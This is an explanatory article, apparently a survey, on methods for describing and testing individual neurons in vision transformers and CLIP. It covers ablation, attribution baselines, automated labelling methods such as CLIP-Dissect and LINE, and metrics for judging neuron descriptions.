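# Explaining individual neurons in vision transformers and CLIP, and testing the explanations against attribution baselines

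## Neurons in vision transformers and what it means to explain one

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers that a classifier can use to identify what the image shows. It contains tens of thousands of hidden units, or neurons, each of which computes a simple function of its inputs. Training sets their weights without anyone assigning them roles, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a particular neuron does. They have built methods that attach a word or phrase to a neuron, measure what it adds to the network's output, or score how much a single prediction depends on it. Much of this work concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in the same space, because this lets researchers compare the inside of an image network with words.

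Most of these methods take more work than simply picking the neurons with the largest values, or ignoring the neurons and drawing a heatmap over the image. Whether the extra work helps has to be tested, and the answer depends on what "explaining a neuron" means.

### From patches to a class token

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. The network cuts the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-by-224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector (768 numbers long in the Base size, ViT-B), and the network adds a learned position embedding that encodes the patch's location in the image. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. The network adds one more token, the class token, at the start of the sequence. This token begins with the same learned value for every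 image and corresponds to no part of the picture, but its final state represents the whole image.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-B and 24 in the larger ViT-L. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) part, which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the tokens. Each adds its output to what is already there:

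$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{norm}(z))$

$z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(z'))$

Here $z$ holds all the token vectors, and "norm" is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. The running sum is called the residual stream. So the final class token is its starting value plus everything the attention and MLP layers added to it.

The neurons sit in the MLP. In ViT-B the MLP multiplies a token's 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each through a nonlinearity (GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost alone and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768. A neuron is one of those 3,072 channels, read after the nonlinearity. For neuron $n$ and token $i$, with $x_i$ the normalised token:

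$a_{n,i} = \mathrm{GELU}(u_n \cdot x_i + b_n)$, and the neuron adds $a_{n,i}\, w_n$ to token $i$.

The input weights $u_n$ and the bias $b_n$ determine which patterns make the neuron's value large. The output weights $w_n$ are a fixed direction, and the neuron's value sets how much of that direction is added to a token. ViT-B has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 such neurons, and ViT-L has 24 × 4,096 = 98,304. Some authors use "neuron" for whole layers or other hidden variables, but *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) and *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both use it for an MLP channel.

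A neuron has one value per token, so it has 197 values on the image above. "The activation of this neuron on this image" is therefore undefined until someone specifies whether it means the largest value, the average, or the value at the class token. The classifier uses only the class token. A neuron that is active on a patch with a dog's ear changes that patch's token, but the change affects the output only if a later attention layer carries it to the class token. No attention layer follows the last MLP, so the values of its neurons on patch tokens have no effect on the prediction.

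### CLIP and the comparison with words

An ordinary image classifier ends in a fixed set of outputs, one per class. CLIP has no such set. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear map into a shared space, and training compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity:

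$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \dfrac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and their lengths do not affect it. In a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones.

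CLIP can classify images into any list of classes the user chooses. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned constant and applies a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, matching a ResNet-50 (an older convolutional network) trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.

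When CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, the residual stream lets us split the image vector into contributions from each layer. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this split. The image vector is a linear projection $P$ of the final class token, which is the sum of its starting value and the additions from each attention and MLP layer. The image vector is therefore the sum of $P$ applied to each of these terms, and each projected term is a vector in the same space as the encoded sentences. The dot product of one layer's projected term with the vector for "a photo of a dog" shows whether that layer pushed the image towards "dog". *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) begins from the same sum. The split is exact only if the divisor in the final layer normalisation, which depends on the whole token, is held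 at its value for the given image.

In a vision transformer with an ordinary classification head, one can compare internal vectors only with the weights of the classes it was trained on. Testing for other concepts, such as "snowy" or "refreshments", requires an outside model that can encode those words.

### Three questions about one neuron

Explaining a neuron can mean identifying what in the input activates it, what it contributes to the output, or how much a given prediction depends on it.

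Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, separate what activates a neuron from what it does to the output by writing each as a function. An input-based explanation approximates the map from an image to the neuron's value. An output-based explanation approximates the map from the neuron's value to the network's output, with all the other neurons in its layer held at their values for a given image. They count most existing explanations as input-based and think an ideal one would cover both functions, possibly with two different descriptions. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use terms that neuroscience has had for decades. A unit's receptive field is what activates it, its projective field is what it affects downstream, and its contribution on a given input combines the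 two.

The concept that activates a feature can differ from the concept it promotes in the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that activates on sentences about business and finance and pushes the output towards the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither suggests alone. Across several language models, descriptions based on activating inputs were mostly better than output-centric ones at predicting what triggers a feature, and mostly worse at predicting how it affects the generated text.

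How much a prediction depends on a neuron is a separate question, because the answer varies with the image and the set of competing answers. Suppose a neuron in CLIP is active on bars and wire mesh, and its contribution at the output raises an image's similarity to "tiger" and to "lion" by 0.01 each but doesn't change its similarity to "tabby cat", perhaps because so many training photos of big cats came from zoos. Now take two photos on which the neuron is equally active, one of a tiger in a cage and one of a tabby behind a garden fence. The table gives made-up similarities with and without the neuron's contribution, and the probability of "tiger" if CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax.

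| Photo | Neuron | tiger | lion | tabby cat | Probability of "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caged tiger | present | 0.290 | 0.220 | 0.210 | 99.9% |
| Caged tiger | removed | 0.280 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 99.8% |
| Tabby behind fence | present | 0.252 | 0.220 | 0.248 | 58% |
| Tabby behind fence | removed | 0.242 | 0.210 | 0.248 | 35% |

The neuron activates on fences and contributes "zoo animal" to the output. The prediction for the caged tiger hardly depends on it, but the mistake about the tabby depends on it entirely. The labels "fence" and "big cat" are compatible, since one describes what activates the neuron and the other describes its effect, but a reader couldn't tell from either label which prediction would change without the neuron.

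CLIP's use of cosine similarity adds another way for contribution and dependence to differ. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, work out how much a text similarity $y$ would change if one component of the image representation went to zero. (Their components are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a few active features at a time, but the algebra carries over.) To a first approximation, and leaving normalisation constants aside, the change is proportional to

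$\cos(v,t) - y\,\cos(v,x)$

where $v$ is the direction in which the component pushes, $t$ the text vector and $x$ the image vector. The first term is the one people usually look at, whether the component points towards the text. The second corrects for the fact that only direction counts. If $v$ points exactly along $x$, the two terms cancel, and shrinking the component just makes the image vector shorter. Such a component adds to the dot product with every text that resembles the image and makes no difference to any of the similarities.

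### Neurons with several meanings

All three questions are harder to answer for a polysemantic neuron, which responds to, or writes towards, several unrelated concepts. Gandelsman and colleagues give the example of neuron 2914 in layer 9 of a ViT-B CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. The common words that best match its output direction include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it has its largest effect show both cars and boats. The list also includes "cirrus", so even the broad label "vehicles" would not cover every word.

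The usual explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' activity patterns overlap (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*). When a neuron represents several concepts, explanations of it are harder to test. A one-word description may be correct but cover only part of what the neuron does, and removing the neuron disturbs all of its concepts at once.

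### Removing, averaging and doubling

The table above shows a neuron removed by subtraction. In a real network, researchers change the neuron's value and watch the output. Zero-ablation sets the value to zero, and mean-ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. The choice matters for a neuron whose value is never near zero. If the value is 2.0 on most images and 2.5 on images of fences, zero-ablation on a fence image removes 2.5, most of which is a constant that later layers have always received. Mean-ablation removes only about 0.5, the part that distinguishes the fence image from others. Wang and colleagues zero neurons and also double their values, an operation they call enhancement. If a neuron supports the correct answer, the model's accuracy should fall when the neuron is zeroed and rise when it is doubled.

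The measured effect also depends on how far the change is allowed to spread. Replacing the neuron's value and recomputing every later layer gives the neuron's total or "indirect" effect. One can instead replace only its contribution along a particular route. Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) studied the direct route, which runs from the MLP layers through the residual stream to the output with no later layer in between. When they mean-ablated the contributions of all the model's MLPs along this route, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in a ViT-B model, and by less than two points in two larger ones.

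The experiment left intact the effects that CLIP's neurons have through later attention layers, which the 2024 paper calls second-order effects, so it doesn't show that CLIP could do without its neurons. Recomputing every layer has a different weakness, because later components can compensate for part of what an ablation removed. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Two kinds of baseline

A new method for finding important neurons should be compared with a simple baseline. The simplest is to rank neurons by activation. Wang and colleagues run the image through the network once and take the neuron with the largest activation in each layer, which requires no labels or gradients.

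There are good reasons to expect problems with picking the most active neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025), on language models, points out that a very active neuron may barely change the hidden state if its output weights are small. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), on vision-language models, adds that active neurons may be polysemantic or inhibitory, or may write information that later attention filters out. Melander and colleagues compared activations with contributions to the top class, mostly in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. There the activations cannot be negative, but the contributions are both positive and negative, and at every layer the contributions are concentrated in fewer channels than the activations. None of this work shows how often the most active neurons in a vision transformer are the wrong ones to pick.

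A ranking by activation also returns the same neurons whether one asks why the model predicted "tiger" or why it did not predict "tabby cat", whereas gradient-based rankings depend on the output being explained. The basic score multiplies a neuron's value by the gradient, the rate at which the chosen output changes as that value changes. This product approximates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Integrated gradients refine the score by averaging the gradient as the value increases from zero to its actual level. Papers that propose a new neuron score often use an older gradient-based score as a second baseline.

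Heatmaps are a different kind of baseline because they score image regions, not neurons. GradCAM weights a layer's spatial feature maps by the gradient of a class score, and attention rollout multiplies attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the class token. Both can show that the model's answer came from the left half of the picture, but not whether stripes or bars in that half made the difference. Gandelsman and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that heatmaps also cannot show the effect of attributes with no particular location, such as an object's size or shape.

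A heatmap gives one number per patch and a neuron ranking gives one number per neuron, so comparing them requires converting one into the other. The usual method is to arrange each selected neuron's patch values on the image's patch grid, average the resulting maps, and check whether the bright area covers the object. This tests whether the selected neurons are active in the right place, which they can be without influencing the prediction.

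## Describing a neuron by the images that activate it

The simplest way to describe a neuron is to look at the images that activate it. Researchers run a probing dataset through the network, record the neuron's value on every image, and keep the few images with the highest values, or the regions of those images where the neuron is most active. They then look for a word or phrase that describes them. The resulting description covers only what activates the neuron, so finding what the neuron adds to the output requires other methods, such as text decomposition.

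The methods differ in how they do the matching. Some rely on a person, while others replace the person with labelled pixels, a captioning model, CLIP or a language model. They also differ in what they call a "neuron", which matters a lot for transformers. Most of these methods began with convolutional networks, where a neuron is a channel, one pattern detector applied at every position in the image. Researchers who applied them to vision transformers have mostly used the last layer's output vector. Each entry of that vector, or "unit", combines the output of every layer and is not a single MLP neuron.

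### Labelled pixels, human inspection and captions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the matching for convolutional networks. They scored each unit against images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, spell out the rule. Stretch the unit's activation map to the size of the image, and mark the positions where the value is among the unit's top 0.5% over the whole dataset. Then compare this mask $M_k$ with the pixels $L_c$ that carry the label $c$:

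$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \dfrac{\sum_i |M_k(x_i)\cap L_c(x_i)|}{\sum_i |M_k(x_i)\cup L_c(x_i)|}$

The unit counts as a detector of $c$ if this ratio, intersection over union, exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If the two masks are equal in size, a unit can be labeled "car" even when about 92% of its active area lies outside the car pixels. The method also requires someone to label every pixel, and it can only find concepts that are among the labels.

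In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh's team returned to having people inspect neurons, this time in CLIP. They studied RN50x4, a CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50, not a transformer. For each neuron, the team looked at the dataset images that activated it most and at synthetic images optimised to increase its activation. OpenAI reported that most of the neurons were readily interpretable, often at a surprisingly abstract level. One responds to a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". The team went beyond inspection by using this description to predict a mistake, and could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding such text to the picture.

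The same project revealed a limit of describing neurons one at a time. CLIP can often identify photos taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but the team found no "San Francisco" neuron. They suspect that the information lies along a direction that involves many neurons.

Inspection by hand takes a lot of labour. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which trains a model to write the descriptions. Its training data, as *DeViL* (2023) summarises them, are over 50,000 human descriptions of sets of image regions. For each neuron of several known networks, such as ResNet and AlexNet, people saw the top 15 images with everything masked out except the regions where the neuron was active. MILAN then chooses the description $s$ for a new neuron's regions $M$ by maximising

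$\log p(s\mid M) - \lambda \log p(s)$

According to *CoSy* (2024), an image-captioning network estimates the first term and a small language model estimates the second. Without the second term, MILAN would choose generic phrases that fit almost any set of image regions. MILAN can produce phrases that aren't on a predefined list, but it depends on the human descriptions it learned from and may do badly on networks and images unlike those used to collect them.

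### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng's method uses a CLIP model to connect a set of unlabeled images with a list of candidate words (by default the 20,000 most common in English). It doesn't need the pixel labels or training that earlier methods relied on.

CLIP encodes every probing image $x_i$ as a vector $I_i$ and every candidate concept $t_m$ as a vector $T_m$. The dot products $P_{i,m} = I_i\cdot T_m$ form a matrix with one row per image and one column per concept, so the column for "kitchen" contains CLIP's score for how well each image matches "kitchen". The network under study then processes the same images. Averaging unit $k$'s activation map gives one number per image, and these numbers form the activation vector $q_k$. The unit's label is the concept whose column best matches $q_k$.

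The definition of "best matches" makes a large difference. Cosine similarity between the column and $q_k$ does badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. The version that worked best, SoftWPMI, first turns each row of $P$ into probabilities with a softmax over the concepts, $p(t_m\mid x_i)$. It then computes

$\mathrm{score}(t_m,k)=\sum_i \log\!\big(1 + r_{ik}\,(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t_m)$

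Here $r_{ik}$ is the assumed probability that image $i$ really shows what unit $k$ detects. Oikarinen and Weng decrease it linearly from 0.998 for the unit's top image to 0.97 for its hundredth, and set it to zero for all others. An image with $r=0$ adds $\log 1 = 0$ to the score. An image with $r=0.97$ that does not fit the concept at all adds $\log 0.03$, about −3.5, so one stray image can't rule out a good label, as it could if $r$ were 1. The last term lowers the score of words that also suit the top images of the layer's other units. The method uses $q_k$ only to select and rank the top hundred images, so the label doesn't depend on how strongly the unit responded to them or on how it responded to the rest of the dataset.

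Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the output layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, where each unit's correct label is its class name. With the 1,000 class names as candidates and ImageNet's validation images as the probing set, SoftWPMI found the exact name for 95.0% of the units, while cosine similarity found it for 15.9%. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, with the same concept list for both methods, CLIP-Dissect got 58% right and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used the pixel labels. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55.

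Hidden units have no known correct label, so people rated the labels against each unit's ten top images. Crowd workers gave an average of 3.57 out of 5 across five layers of the two ResNets. Labels drawn at random from the word list still got 2.61, which suggests that such ratings are lenient. In a smaller study with two raters, about 65% of the units had an average score that corresponded to a good description, and the middle layers were the hardest to describe.

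For transformers, the only evidence for the method is a set of examples. Oikarinen and Weng applied it to the units after the encoder in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They displayed the units that the method scored as most interpretable, but reported no accuracy or ratings for this model. Many of the displayed units were labelled as places, such as "kitchens" and "highways", which is odd for a network trained to name objects. If the method is applied to CLIP's own image encoder, CLIP is also used to label its own units, so an error in how it represents images could affect both the activations and the labels.

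### A language model that proposes and an image generator that tests

Choosing a neuron's description from a fixed list limits it to the words on that list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single lookup with a search.

1. Run 50 photos from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network and average the unit's value per class. Put the five best class names and five random ones on a scoreboard.
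2. Show the scoreboard to a language model (Llama 3.1 8B), together with the concepts it has already proposed, and ask for one new concept of one to three words.
3. Have a text-to-image model (Stable Diffusion XL) make five pictures of the concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
4. Run the pictures through the network. The concept's score is the unit's average value on them, and it goes on the scoreboard. The ten starting names get their scores in the same way.
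5. After ten rounds, ask the language model for one concept that sums up the top three, and score that as well. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

In one example, the search improved the description of a unit in a ResNet-50 trained on places. The search started with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no later proposal scored nearly as high.

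Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on the last pooled layer of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and on two transformers, DINOv3 and a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They did not test a CLIP model. DINOv3 has the same architecture as the ViT-B/16 but was trained on unlabelled images. In both transformers, the units were entries of the final vectors. The baselines were CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). INVERT picks the labelled concept that best separates high activations from low ones. DnD captions crops of the top images and has a language model summarise the captions.

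The table gives the transformer results, each averaged over 100 units. AUC is the probability that a generated picture of the labelled concept activates the unit more than a random photo, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The correlation is between the unit's activations over a whole dataset and another image-text model's scores for how well each image fits the label. "Start only" is LINE stopped before the first round.

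| Model | Measure | LINE | Start only | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | Correlation | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| DINOv3 | Correlation | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

LINE clearly has the best AUC, but it already has most of its lead before the language model's first round. The rounds slightly worsened the labels' correlation scores. Across all the models, the language model supplied the winning label for about a quarter of the units.

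The comparison with CLIP-Dissect is also less fair than it looks. LINE and INVERT started from ImageNet's class names, while CLIP-Dissect chose from common English words. The benchmark's original setup added the class names to CLIP-Dissect's list, which raised its scores, but Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them. A bug in DnD's cropping code lowered its transformer scores.

LINE may have another advantage on AUC, because the benchmark makes its test pictures with the same image generator that LINE uses for its search. Zaigrajew and colleagues checked this by giving LINE a different generator, FLUX. The AUC fell to 0.92 for ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for DINOv3, still well above the baselines, so the shared generator explains only a little of the lead.

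The correlations are tiny for every method. A label can name something that activates a unit very strongly and still predict almost nothing about how the unit's value varies across ordinary images.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by editing photos. They took images that strongly activated a unit of the places-trained ResNet-50, prompted an image-editing model to "Remove the {concept} from the image", with LINE's label as the concept, and ran the edited images through the network. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the matching unit's activation to nearly zero, and altering or removing a barometer lowered a third unit's activation.

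Removing an object from a photo and measuring the change in activation gives better evidence than a good-looking row of top images, because the rest of the scene stays roughly the same. However, the editor sometimes left the object in or changed something unrelated. For one unit, the activation went up in one of six edits. Some edited images also came back at a different resolution, which can lower activations by itself. Removing a different object from the same photo would show how much of a drop comes from the editing. The test covered selected units of a convolutional network, so it is weak evidence about transformers.

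### Checking a hypothesis before accepting it

LINE always returns its best-scoring concept, even when that concept scores poorly. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that some neurons have no clear function and that a method should be able to leave them unlabeled.

The "select" step computes, for each unit, the ratio of the 99th percentile of its activations to their median. A unit that is moderately active on everything has a low ratio, and the step drops any unit whose ratio is below 10. It keeps the top 20 images for each remaining unit.

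To form hypotheses, the method crops each image to the region where the unit is most active, then clusters the crops by visual similarity, choosing the number of clusters with a standard measure of cluster quality. It then uses CLIP to choose the two concepts from a fixed list that best fit each cluster. A unit that responds to two kinds of thing can therefore get two sets of labels.

The "verify" step uses a text-to-image model to generate images of each candidate concept. The activation rate is the share of these images that activate the unit above the threshold for its top 1% of probing images. For one ResNet-18 unit, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, though both came from images with high activation. The method discards every candidate concept whose rate is below the average.

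Ji and colleagues compared the method with six others, including CLIP-Dissect, DnD, MILAN and Network Dissection, on the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Its mean activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect with the same 3,000-word list and 51.5% for DnD. But the method also uses the activation rate to decide which hypotheses to keep. If the two labels above were the only hypotheses, their mean would be 62%, and discarding the worse one would raise it to 98% without improving any description. Without this filter, the verify step, the method's mean is 72.9%. That figure is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's, but it still benefits from dropping the units with no clear preference. The baselines' figures use neither filter.

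The filter keeps only labels that have passed a check, so it leaves some units undescribed. The check works less well when the image generator can't produce the right kind of image. The mean rate was 75.5% on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, compared with 84.4% on one trained on images of ordinary places.

The study's transformer was again a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, not CLIP. On the output layer, where the correct names are known, the study's labels had a similarity of 0.786 to the class names, compared with 0.754 for CLIP-Dissect using the same word list. In the second-to-last layer, the study's labels tend to be more specific than the baselines', such as "bristles of various colors" where others gave "brush", and "short dense coat" where others gave "dog". A more specific label isn't necessarily more correct, since a unit that responds to dogs in general would also respond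 to short-haired ones.

### Limited vocabularies and weaker responses

Any method that picks the best match from a list returns a label even when the right one isn't on the list. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit of a ResNet-152 "music", though neither MILAN nor human annotators could find a clear concept for it. It labelled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra", and one that probably detects blue "underwater". The human annotators made the second mistake too. On ResNet-50's output layer, with the same images each time, the average similarity between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the true class names was 0.42 with Network Dissection's concept list, 0.53 with 20,000 English words and 0.97 with the class names themselves.

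A language model loosens this restriction but doesn't remove it. When Zaigrajew and colleagues cut LINE's starting list to a tenth of its size, AUC on ViT-B/16 fell from 0.95 to 0.89. For a unit associated with the class "bathing cap", LINE's final label was "graduation attire", a weak result they attribute partly to starting names unrelated to the feature. LINE also can't properly score a concept that its image generator can't draw, such as "weighted axis", one of its proposals for the weightlifting unit.

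Labels based on too few top images can also mislead. MILAN's annotators saw 15 per neuron, Ji and colleagues use 20, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100. Oikarinen and Weng examined lower-ranked images for the most interpretable units of their two ResNets. Images from the top 0.1% mostly matched the label, but many from the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to it. Labels for colour units matched these lower-ranked images better than labels for object units did. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because a probing set has a limited number of pictures of any one object. In a set of 50,000 images, though, the top 5% is 2,500 images, and if the unit's activity on them affects the output, a label based on the top 50 misses most of that activity.

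### Units with several features

Searching for the highest score makes polysemantic units even harder to label. In the weightlifting example, the best starting concept was "pool table", which has little to do with dumbbells. Once "weightlifting" had scored well, LINE's language model kept proposing bars and weights and never explored what pool tables had in common with other things. Its final summary, "table-based exercise", combined the two and scored 0.66, below "pool table" alone. Joining the top three concepts into one description helped more, raising the correlation on ViT-B/16 from 0.026 to 0.036.

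Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for units with several features inside CLIP itself, in the image encoder of ViT-L/14. Photographs contain too many things at once to tell what a unit responds to, so they made 500 simple images. Each has one to five objects, with five possible shapes, six colours and five positions, which makes 16 features. For every unit they took the 30 images with the highest activation, counted how often each feature occurred, and divided by the total to get shares $a_1,\dots,a_{16}$. The entropy of the shares,

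$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i \log a_i$

is low when a few features dominate and high when all occur about equally often. They call the units with the lowest entropy feature neurons.

Several of these units responded to more than one feature. A unit in layer 16 was most active on circles, squares and the colour pink. Its activation stayed low everywhere on a picture with only a triangle. A unit in layer 18 was most active on pink and black shapes, and one in layer 22 was most active on circles, pentagons and the middle position.

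This does not prove superposition in individual neurons, although Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues take it as proof. They recorded the output of each MLP, which has 1,024 entries per layer, or 24,576 in all. Each entry is a weighted sum over that layer's 4,096 neurons, so it would respond to several features even if every neuron responded to exactly one. The entropy is also hard to interpret, because every object has a shape, a colour and a position. If a unit responds only to red, and its top images show single red objects of random shape in random places, its entropy is about 2.17 (with natural logarithms), not far below the 2.77 of a unit with no preference. A response to circles and squares but not triangles could also reflect one property that the two shapes share.

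They also asked whether mixed units explain CLIP's tendency to attach attributes to the wrong object, such as responding to "a green square" when the picture shows a red square and a green circle. For each pair of features, they computed a superposition score over the 1,000 units with the lowest entropy and compared it with how well CLIP's final vectors separate the two features. Pairs with higher scores were less well separated, though they note that the correlation was weak. The score adds up the units' shares for the two features, so it can't distinguish superposition, where each unit responds to both features, from a case where half the units respond to one feature and half to the other.

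### Units activated by something missing

A unit's top images don't show which concepts lower its activation. Suppose a unit's activation rises when the picture contains a collie's snout and falls when it contains features of a Leonberger, another large dog. Its top images will all be collies, and any method described so far will label it "collie". Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that such a unit encodes the absence of a concept. Their definition is causal: adding the concept while holding the rest of the image fixed lowers the unit's activation. To build such a unit, a network needs only a negative weight from a detector of that concept and some other source of activation, such as a different concept or the bias, to keep the unit active when the first concept is missing.

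To measure how common this is, they took three ImageNet classifiers and found the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a random corner of each image. The patch was either random, one of those that activated the unit most, or one of the eight that activated it least in a search over ImageNet's validation images. The table shows the average activation after the patch was added.

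| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while random patches removed very little. This difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues also tested concepts from an extension of Network Dissection that can give units labels such as "water but NOT blue". Patches with the NOT concept lowered activation no more than random ones did. In that method, NOT means only that the unit and the concept rarely overlap in the dataset, which doesn't show that the concept suppresses the unit.

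The transformer result is weaker than the count of 615 suggests. The class token hardly reacted to the patches, so Hesse and colleagues instead used the minimum of the unit's value over all tokens. A patch 48 pixels wide fills about nine tokens of a ViT-B/16. If the unit's value is low on those nine, the minimum falls, even if the value is unchanged on the tokens that made the image a top image. So the experiment shows that some patches give these units low values, but not that the patches suppress the units' response to something else.

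There is evidence that missing concepts affect ResNet-50's predictions. Hesse and colleagues took the most important channel for an image and pasted eight of the patches that activate it least along the image's border. This changed the predicted class in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Much of this effect comes from the new content in the patches, which can count as evidence for another class. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the predicted class changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

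The best evidence for transformers comes from a different experiment on photos of skin lesions. Hesse and colleagues put a coloured patch into every benign training image and into no malignant one. A ViT-B/16 trained on these images learned the shortcut and scored 16% accuracy on test images where the malignant lesions had the patches instead. Penalising the network during training for counting the patch towards "benign" raised accuracy to 56%, and also penalising it for counting the patch against "malignant" raised it to 60%. The extra four points are consistent with the network having also treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, though the gain is small. In a ResNet-50 variant, adding the second penalty raised accuracy from 41% to 59%.

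## Measuring whether a description fits a neuron

LINE's labels for transformer units scored very well on AUC and close to zero on correlation. Whether the labels are good depends on which measure is more trustworthy. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues addressed this question by writing nearly all existing tests of neuron descriptions in a common form, which they call NeuronEval, and then evaluating the tests themselves.

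### Two vectors and a metric

The neuron's activation vector $a$ holds one value for each of $n$ probing images. The concept vector $c$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for how clearly each image shows the concept in the description. If three out of four raters see a dog in the seventh image, then $c_7 = 0.75$ for "dog". These numbers can also come from a dataset's labels, an image-text model, or the prompts used to generate the images. A metric then turns $a$ and $c$ into one score.

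Several metrics need yes-or-no values. Let $A$ be the set of images on which the neuron is active, usually a small top percentage, and $C$ the set of images with $c_i \ge 0.5$. Then

$\text{recall} = \dfrac{|A\cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \dfrac{|A\cap C|}{|C|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \dfrac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$

Here, the concept is the predictor and the neuron's activation is the outcome. Precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating images that show the concept. Some papers treat the neuron as the predictor, which swaps precision and recall. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

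Other metrics use the neuron's actual values. Correlation and mean activation difference (MAD) are

$r = \dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_i \dfrac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c} \qquad \text{MAD} = \underset{i\in C}{\text{mean}}\; a_i \;-\; \underset{i\notin C}{\text{mean}}\; a_i$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are averages and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ standard deviations. Cosine similarity is the same as correlation except that it skips the subtraction of the averages.

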